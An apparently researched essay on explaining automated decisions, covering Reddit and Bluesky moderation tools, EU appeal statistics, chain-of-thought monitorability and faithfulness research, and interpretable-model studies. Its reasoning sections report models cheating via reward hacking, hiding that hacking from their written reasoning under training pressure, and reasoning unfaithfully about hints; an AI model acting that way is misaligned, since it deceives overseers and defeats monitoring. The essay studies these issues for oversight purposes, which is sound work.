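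For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) studied AutoModerator by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 moderators. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) summarizes the study as finding that the program saves time and may spare moderators some distress, but that people still have to correct its mistakes. Moderators can read a rule without knowing how many innocent comments it will match.

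*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a comment that AutoModerator removed for containing the word "entrenched", because a filter for banned transgender topics included the string "tren". Another subreddit's racism filter caught someone who had called themselves a "europoor". Because the log for the first comment recorded the matching string, a moderator could find the fault at once and restrict the rule to whole words.

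Alipour and colleagues analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits, ending in November 2022. About one in seven belonged to a case in which moderators had taken conflicting actions, and bots were involved in almost half of those. Of the sequences in which a bot acted first and a person last, 93% began with the bot removing a comment and a person restoring it. This is not the bots' error rate, because it leaves out removals that nobody reversed and because some bots deliberately hold every comment until a person has looked at it. The subreddits were also mostly political or controversial. Moderators rarely disagreed about rules on links and formatting, where a pattern can capture everything that matters.

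### Trained classifiers

A moderation classifier is usually a neural network that learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled as acceptable or not. It gives each new post a score, and the platform chooses the score at which it acts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is not given the policy itself and has to infer it from the labels.

An auditor with access to the labels could check how people had labelled posts that quote slurs to condemn them, but nobody can read what the network learned from those labels. If the parent's post scored 0.83 against a cutoff of 0.70, the reason might be that the slur appeared mostly in abusive posts during training, but the auditor couldn't confirm this by reading the model.

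*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test of five commercial moderation services, conducted from the outside with more than five million queries. The services over-flagged posts that argued against hate or used reclaimed slurs, and missed hate that avoided obvious words. Using SHAP, the team found that words for groups, such as "black", often raised scores.

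The services also served some groups better than others. These are AUC figures for ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly veiled hate speech:

| Service | Posts about women | Posts about LGBTQIA+ people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Microsoft | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Perspective (from Google's sister company Jigsaw) | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The team calculated each figure by mixing posts about the group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. Microsoft's service did no better than guessing on posts about LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's did better on those posts than on posts about women, so this pattern isn't inevitable. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, so results on real posts may differ.

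A bad cutoff can make a classifier look worse than it is. On all of ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but missed 75% of the hateful posts, while wrongly flagging only 1% of the harmless ones. A lower cutoff would have caught more of the hateful posts but also flagged more of the harmless ones. Platforms can publish and debate their cutoffs even if they can't explain the classifier's scores.

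*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) shows how a readable summary of a classifier can help reveal a hidden fault. The researchers extracted the words that most influenced classifiers for different Reddit communities, and noticed that "mod" and "moderator" scored highly in many of them. This led them to test 60 classifiers on 50 harmless chatbot-written comments containing "mod", and 16 classifiers flagged all 50. The researchers caution that the artificial comments may have been odd enough to trigger the classifiers.

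### Models that apply a written policy

A language model can take the policy and the post as input and return a decision with reasons. If the policy allows a slur when the author quotes it to condemn it, the model can apply that exception to the parent's post. Moderators can read the policy and the stated reasons, and they can change the policy without retraining the model. They can't follow the calculation that produced the decision, and the stated reasons may not reflect it.

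Earlier language models usually misjudged posts like the parent's. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three models on HateCheck, a set of short test posts, after giving them various definitions of hate speech. On posts that quoted hate speech to counter it, Llama 3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Newer models do much better on HateCheck as a whole. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four, and all had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful posts and on harmless ones) above 0.95.

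In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and use with their own policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to judge each text under several policies and got credit only if every judgement was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner. Under this scoring, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would succeed on only 47% of texts.

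OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that it may be worth building one for more complex risks. It doesn't say how large the difference is. A platform that wants its model to work from a readable policy may have to give up some accuracy, as a lender does with a points score. In return, the platform can change a rule quickly, and outsiders can criticise the wording. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-written policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which parents could also read.

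The technical report also warns that the model's reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, so a moderator who reads the reasoning to check a decision might find a rule that isn't in the policy.

### A test on Bluesky

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared policy-applying models with the system that the social network Bluesky already uses, which combines software and human moderators. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts by hand under Bluesky's policy, which covers nudity and gore as well as abuse. These are the results for a random sample of about 1,000 posts:

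| System | Flags that were correct | Violating posts flagged | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |

The first column of percentages is called precision and the second recall. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that Gemini's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system. If the same rates held for a million posts, 27,000 of which broke the rules, Gemini would flag about 18,000 of those and about 15,000 harmless posts. Bluesky's system would flag only about 3,200 violating posts, but hardly any harmless ones. Gemini is clearly better if people check each flag, but not if the platform deletes flagged posts automatically. The rates are rough because only about 25 posts in the sample broke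 the rules.

Adding detailed rules to a policy that only listed labels roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But when the researchers asked Gemma 4 for supporting rules on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, it never cited half of the policy's 177 rules. When two models disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different rules. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

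The cost of moderating every post depends on the model. Bluesky's users published 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, or about 2,600 a minute. Gemma 4 processed 49 posts with images per minute, so roughly 53 copies could have kept up. Running Gemini on the 4,000 test posts with the full policy cost about $49, which would come to about $45,000 a day for all of Bluesky. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing for some of its recent launches.

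### Which groups and languages lose out

To check whether their four models treated groups alike, Wang and Song took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck and filled each with seven groups in turn, so that only the target changed. For the 325 hateful templates, they calculated

excess miss rate for women = average of (1 if the model missed the statement about women, otherwise 0) − (share of the other six groups for which it missed the same statement)

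If a model misses "I really can't stand women like you" and the matching sentence for just one of the other six groups, that template contributes 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, to the excess. The excess was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash.

Hy4's stated reasons suggest why it missed hate against women. In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statement about women, it described the sentence as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and adding it made one model miss more hate against them. A moderator who read only the definition would have predicted the additional misses for immigrants but not the remaining gap for women.

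The differences between languages may be larger. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to modern multilingual models, in eleven languages. The test used pairs of posts that look alike but do different things, such as a slur used in an attack and the same slur used in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Replacing a keyword list with a stronger model therefore widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

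Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online-safety company, which gives them an interest in showing that existing systems fail. However, other work has found similar problems. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) found that several open models struggled with Tamil and Tagalog. Sabadin and colleagues also explain that a platform should report missed hate as well as false alarms, because a system that flags nothing in a language would appear to treat its speakers fairly if false alarms were the only measure.

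An older method is sometimes more accurate than a newer model for posts in languages with little training data. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that in six of seven such languages, translating posts into English and running an ordinary English classifier worked better than asking a language model to judge the posts.

### How platforms divide the work

Large platforms combine these methods. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers are now the first line of moderation on almost all of them, while people mostly review edge cases and appeals or label training data. On Bluesky, software labels nudity, gore and self-harm, and human moderators decide whether a post is rude, intolerant or threatening.

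OpenAI runs its own systems in stages to save money. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers select content that might matter, and Safety Reasoner then judges it against a detailed policy. If the classifiers forward 5% of content, the expensive model has 95% less to judge, but it never checks the content they miss against the policy. On a platform that worked this way, the slur would probably send the parent's post to the second stage, where the policy's exception could keep it from being removed. A veiled insult with no suspicious words might never get that far, so the readable stage would correct false alarms much better than missed hate.

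### Statements of reasons and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict a post. According to the European Commission, the statement must be clear and specific and cite the law or the term of service that the post broke. It must also disclose any automation used in the decision. Platforms submit these statements to the public *DSA Transparency Database*, an arrangement that *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) calls "automated transparency".

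The parent might receive a notice that says, "Your post broke our rule against hate speech. We detected it and removed it automatically." This notice would be true whichever kind of system the platform used. If the platform used a keyword rule, it could add the word that matched, and if it used a policy-applying model, it could add the clause the model cited. If it used a classifier, it would have only a category and a score to add.

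The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms and conditions rather than removing content reported as illegal. The rules can be long. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's.

Users can also appeal to the platform, and the Act bars platforms from deciding appeals by software alone. Users have appealed 165 million decisions since the Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them. That figure can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong, and because the platforms were reviewing their own decisions.

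Users who lose a dispute with a platform can take it to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 2,900 decisions in which the centre reviewed the content, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. It overturned 35 of 77 removals for hate speech (45%) and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave reported hate speech up (70%). These disputes aren't a random sample, but they show that many complaints come from people who want a post taken down.

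The centre's rulings don't bind the platforms, and take 65 days on average. Even if the parent won, the conversation would be long over by then. In 72% of its decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. The appeals figures also don't separate keyword rules from classifiers and language models, so they can't show which leads to fewer mistakes.

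### Whether a readable policy is enough

When a post is removed, a readable policy and a human appeal give the person who wrote it most of the explanation they need, even if the model is opaque. A parent whose post condemned a slur can quote the policy's exception for doing so, and a reviewer can check the post against that exception. This gives people much of what Vredenburgh thinks they are owed, since they can plan what to write, object to the rule and challenge mistakes. A person refused a loan is worse off, because no reviewer can tell from the application whether they would have repaid it.

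The policy helps less when the model in effect applies a different one. A woman who reads that sex is a protected characteristic would reasonably expect the platform to treat abuse of women like abuse of other groups. Hy4 Preview wouldn't do so consistently, and she couldn't discover this from the policy or the handful of posts she had reported. She would find out only if somebody tested the model on matched sentences and published the results. She could at least check a keyword list for the words people use against her, though no list would catch "I really can't stand women like you".

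Neumann and colleagues argue that putting a policy in a prompt can't guarantee that a model will follow it, because the developer may have given the model instructions that take priority, and a post can contain text designed to manipulate the model. They also worry that volunteer moderators will lose their expertise and start rewriting community rules to suit the software. They conclude that language models should only assist human decisions. This rule is sensible for appeals and account suspensions, but applying it to every post would require people to judge nearly four million posts a day on Bluesky alone.

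Human judgement is most valuable where the policy leaves room for disagreement. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models each subreddit's description and rules, and asked them to approve or remove comments. The best model, Llama 70B, averaged an F1 score of 0.61 across the two outcomes on comments that people had moderated without dispute, and about 0.51 on comments where human moderators had disagreed. Guessing would score about 0.5. Stronger models may do better, but the study counted the last moderator's decision as correct, and another moderator might have decided differently.

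## Readable reasoning in language models

A language model that judges a post, a loan application or a referral letter can write out its reasoning before it answers, in text that researchers call its chain of thought. Anyone can read this text, but nobody can follow the billions of weights that produce it, so no leading language model is inspectable. AI laboratories and their customers must instead decide how much money, speed or capability to give up for reasoning that people can read and that reflects how the model reached its answer.

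### How the reasoning arises

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a token that the model writes and then reads on the next pass.

A language model has to use its written text to carry out any long enough series of reasoning steps, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Suppose a model can do four dependent steps in one pass, and working out what a seasonal worker can afford to repay takes twelve. The model then has to write down some intermediate results. It usually writes them in ordinary language, because it learned from text that people wrote.

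Laboratories then train the model by rewarding correct final answers, often without judging the reasoning, so this training puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look respectable. Korbak and colleagues report that models often write something like "Let's hack" before they cheat on a task.

A model needs to write out only the reasoning it can't do in a single pass. Readers see the rest only if the model has a habit of writing it out. This matters for ethically loaded decisions because a model may not need any written steps to let a postcode or a patient's sex tip a close case.

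### Why training can make it less informative

If a laboratory penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can stop cheating or just stop mentioning it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a measurement of this from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any product, that put direct pressure on the reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) rose by 26% during the run, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

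A lender could make the same mistake by training a model not to mention an applicant's neighbourhood in its reasoning. The model might still use the neighbourhood in its decisions but leave it out of the written reasoning.

Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that rewarding polite final answers may change the reasoning too, since the same weights produce both, and that penalizing length may lead a model to skip important steps.

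Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty about the output after reading the reasoning

Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less informative, and the extra stage helped in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict. But reasoning can make a decision predictable without explaining it. If a model refuses half of all applicants, reasoning that consists only of "I will refuse" removes all uncertainty about the decision but gives no reason for it.

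### How researchers test it

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If the model used the second route, the written reasoning may be sensible without having affected the answer.

In the most common test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is A", and look for cases where the hint changes the model's choice. They then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early version in which researchers reordered the options to favour one. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option but never mentioned the order, and they wrote detailed arguments for the option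 even when it was wrong.

Unlike those models, the ones tested in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) were trained to reason at length. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites its finding that such models, when given hints, acknowledged relying on them less than 20% of the time. The result is dated, since newer models have replaced the ones Anthropic tested, but it showed that longer reasoning can't be assumed to be honest.

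Researchers can also test the reasoning by altering it. If they delete or corrupt a step and the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that step. If they reword the text without changing its meaning and the model does worse, the exact wording carried information that a reader can't see. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends using several such tests together, because no single one detects every kind of unfaithfulness.

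Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which leading models could answer "Yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and also when asked whether Y is greater than X, giving an argument each time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

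Readability is easier to measure than faithfulness. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything they would need to reach the same answer. The leading models of the time scored well. But a model can write a complete and correct argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

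### Diagnoses that don't mention the patient's sex

Korbak and colleagues point out that most hint tests use simple questions, which a model can often answer without written reasoning. On a hard question the model needs to write out its reasoning, so the text might be more trustworthy. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on a task similar to one a hospital might want a model to do. A model read up to 22 facts about a patient and chose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without written reasoning.

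For each fact, they ran the model at least a thousand times with the fact in the notes and a thousand times without it, then calculated

minimum share of correct answers that depended on the fact = (accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / accuracy with it

If the model is right in 50% of runs when the notes give the patient's sex and in 40% when they don't, then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers with those notes, or 20%, depended on the patient's sex being given. If the reasoning uses sex in only 1% of the correct answers, it reveals the influence in at most one in twenty of the answers that depended on it.

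In the real test, on the open model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a note about a query on the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never treated either as relevant. The team then took reasoning that the model had written without being given the patient's sex, and revealed the sex just before the model answered. Revealing it this late had only about 7% of the full effect, so sex seems to have shaped the reasoning itself, though the text didn't show it.

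A patient's sex can be relevant to a diagnosis, so using it isn't necessarily a fault. But a doctor reading the reasoning would get a wrong idea of what the diagnosis rested on, and the same could happen with a fact that ought to be irrelevant. The largest model the team tested had 31 billion parameters, well short of the leading models. The method also can't show which individual answers a fact affected, and it would give a perfect score to a model that listed every fact as having mattered.

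### Reasoning that models no longer write down

The argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning has weakened during 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

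Some of this comes from ordinary progress. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026) report that models which are better at predicting text before further training can also do more without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. The team expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but notes that its measurements are an imperfect guide to how well people can monitor a model.

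Models have also gained more control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning on request. By September, according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI described Astra's ability as "substantially higher" than that of two earlier models. This control makes unfaithful reasoning possible but doesn't show how common it is, since a model that can leave something out may still include it.

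Tests of faithfulness itself have had mixed results. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its latest models, but less of it in the more powerful ones.

### The monitorability tax

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gave a second model, the monitor, the reasoning or actions of the model under test and checked how well the monitor could predict something about that model's behaviour. Bürger and colleagues describe the three kinds of question the monitor answers: whether something such as a hint influenced the answer, whether the model used a particular step such as a given theorem, and whether the output had some property, such as code that cheats.

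The team found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. It also found that a small model reasoning at length could match the capability of a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The small model used more computing in total, and this extra computing is called the monitorability tax.

The computing needed to write an answer is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens. If a model with 100 billion weights writes 1,000 tokens per case, and one with 20 billion has to write 8,000 to do as well, the smaller model uses about 1.6 times as much computing.

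large model: 100 × 1,000 = 100,000

small model: 20 × 8,000 = 160,000

The tax in this invented example is 60%. If the large model costs one cent per case, the small one costs 1.6 cents. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would pay an extra $600, far less than the cost of one bad loan. Using the small model to moderate the 1.14 billion posts that Bluesky's users published in ten months would cost nearly $7 million more. The tax is therefore a poor reason for a bank or hospital to accept thinner reasoning, though a platform has better grounds to object to the expense. The small model also takes longer, which may rule it out where a nurse needs an answer immediately.

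However, the finding predates Astra. If the next small models can also do long calculations without writing them down, having them produce more reasoning may reveal less than it did in 2025.

### What the laboratories have done

The July 2025 joint paper asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. Its authors wrote as individuals, so their employers didn't commit to any of this.

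The laboratories have mostly followed the request to publish. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report evidence on whether their models' reasoning is readable, and on how much reading it adds to watching a model's actions alone. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish some tests of faithfulness, while Google DeepMind doesn't do so systematically. No laboratory covers all five indicators that Davies and Bearman propose. The tests differ so much that a customer can't use them to rank the three companies.

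Developers have released models even after reporting that they are harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its earlier models, and released it. Press reports attributed the change to an architecture that lets the model do more reasoning internally, though OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this explanation. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper and has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, but described the model's reasoning as legible and informative.

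A laboratory that rejects a more efficient architecture to keep its models' reasoning readable puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same, and Davies and Bearman think that laboratories may hesitate without assurance that they will. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. A customer shouldn't count on readable reasoning in models a few years from now, although moving beyond this monitoring isn't the same as abandoning it.

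Customers often can't see a model's reasoning even when it exists. *Beyond Training* (2026) recorded what the companies offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning, not the original text. Anthropic could show the text or a summary, but several of its most capable models left it out by default. Google displayed the reasoning in its developer console. A summary is also written after the fact and can omit an important part of the reasoning.

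There is a respectable argument for this secrecy. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing reasoning to all users, because companies would then be under pressure to train it to look safe. A bank that insists on presentable reasoning might get reasoning that only looks safe. Davies and Bearman propose giving the original text to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies. This would protect the text better than showing it to everyone, but a hospital would have to depend on someone else's audit.

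### Models built to be readable inside

A different approach is to simplify the model's internal workings. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which most weights were zero. In the sparsest model, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each part of such a model connects to few others, so people can trace what it does.

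The models learned from Python code, and the team studied them on 20 simple tasks. One was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The team removed every part of the model it could without spoiling its performance on this task, which left a circuit of 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later one copies that information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

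Reading a circuit also exposed a fault in one model. The model closed a list with one bracket or two depending on a signal from the opening brackets, averaged over all the text so far. The team realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did get long lists wrong. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Advocates of inspection hope to find faults this way, by reading the weights rather than by happening on the right test.

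Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same capability, both to train and to use. An answer that costs one cent from an ordinary model would cost between $1 and $10. Gao and colleagues say weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually, but this is still far from understanding a decision about a patient.

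Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, gave up much less. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Just before choosing a word, the model splits its internal state into three parts, so that

score of a word = contribution of labelled concepts + contribution of concepts the model found itself + remainder

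The word "refuse" might score 5.0, with 3.1 from labelled concepts such as bankruptcy, 1.3 from unlabelled ones and 0.6 from the remainder. These contributions add up exactly to the score. An engineer can turn a concept down and see how the output changes. The library has more than 33,000 labelled concepts.

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, the team trained models with and without it, using widely varying amounts of compute. The models with the layer were slightly worse at predicting text, and the gap didn't grow with scale. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a shorter account for the web, also compares Steerling with six ordinary models on seven tests. The last column here leaves out the two mathematics tests.

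| Model | Training computing | Average, all tests | Average without mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Guide Labs describes Steerling as within about 10% of the other models on average, which is roughly right, and ahead of those trained with comparable computing, which leaves out LLaDA. Steerling's lead over the other two comes entirely from mathematics, which its later training emphasised, and without those tests it comes last. Its smaller training budget may explain much of this weaker performance, so the comparison with and without the concept layer is better evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance.

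Steerling isn't as inspectable as a points score, and Guide Labs calls it "not a fully transparent model". A reviewer can see that the bankruptcy concept raised the score of "refuse", but not how the layers beneath connected the application to bankruptcy. Concept-bottleneck models for X-rays have the same weakness.

### What a bank or hospital can use

For a bank or hospital, the written reasoning is most useful for finding mistakes. If it lists two missed payments in March, a loan officer can check the applicant's file. If the file shows none, the officer has good grounds to distrust the decision, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. But reasoning without errors doesn't show that sex or postcode played no part in the decision. A lender that copies its reasons for refusal from the text also can't be sure they are the accurate reasons the law requires.

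The lender can still change a suspected fact and rerun the model, as it would with boosted trees, but a language model's answers vary between runs, so the lender must run it many times. If the model refuses the loan about half the time, 20 runs with the fact and 20 without leave a margin of error of about 31 percentage points on the difference in refusal rates. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about four points. At one cent a run, those 2,000 runs cost $20, which is affordable for a sample of cases but probably not for every applicant. The lender should repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model, since Astra shows that a more capable successor can have less informative reasoning.

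A bank that needs the original text can run an open model on its own computers, as Bürger and colleagues did, though this may mean using a weaker one. It could also use the language model only to copy income, debts and missed payments from an applicant's documents into a form, and make the decision with a points score. An employee could check each entry against the documents, and the bank wouldn't need to know how the model had reasoned.

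## Whether people who can inspect a model catch its faults

Choosing a weaker model so that people can inspect it makes decisions safer only if someone finds its faults and fixes them. Inspection can catch a dangerous fault, as it did with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. But the researchers who caught that pattern were looking for faults, while most people who work with a model are trying to get through a queue of cases.

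### Pricing apartments with a readable formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

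The two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, which works for ordinary apartments but not for unusual ones. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and only $726,000 for the floor area, so anyone who could see it could work out why the price was too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, seeing the formula made participants worse at correcting this mistake. They stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to resemble the rest of the country, had the same result. Both experiments included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model estimated its price best, and people who could see a formula did worst.

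The formula helped people predict the model's output, at least when it had only two inputs. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-input version. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted the model's price.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers calculated

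weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weights for the two-input formula and the opaque eight-input version did not differ significantly. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the predictions for the odd apartments as well as everyone else. Looking at each apartment before seeing the model may have made them notice the extra bathrooms.

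The fourth experiment tested that idea on 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the price. The warning essentially removed that disadvantage and improved people's estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details of a formula distract people from the case in front of them. A deployer could therefore ask staff for their own judgement first, or have software flag unusual cases, and both remedies would also work with an opaque model.

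This is good evidence against relying on front-line users to catch errors in a formula they are given, although the participants were laypeople working on a single task. It is much weaker evidence against inspection by the people who build or audit a model. The researchers had found the weakness themselves by reading the formula. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and then invented apartments to exploit it, which they point out would have been harder with an opaque model.

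### Trees that people misread

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understand readable models better than opaque ones. They surveyed 168 school workers and 168 real estate workers. The school workers saw models that predict whether a pupil will fail, which a school might use to allocate tutoring. The real estate workers saw models that predict whether a house is worth at least $645,000, which a county might use to decide where to send its tax assessors. Each person used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP explanations.

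Participants had to predict the model's output for a particular pupil or house, and to name the input that most affected the model's output overall. Neither task showed a statistically significant difference between readable and opaque models. Participants also rated the readable models as more confusing.

People did worst with the decision tree. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, only 20 correctly named the house's grade as the most important input, while 54 chose one of two measures of its size. With linear regression, 71 of 84 people got it right, and with the unexplained random forest, 45 of 72 did. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the input at the root of the tree or one at the end of a branch. But the input at the root isn't always the most important, because another input can be used in several places further down.

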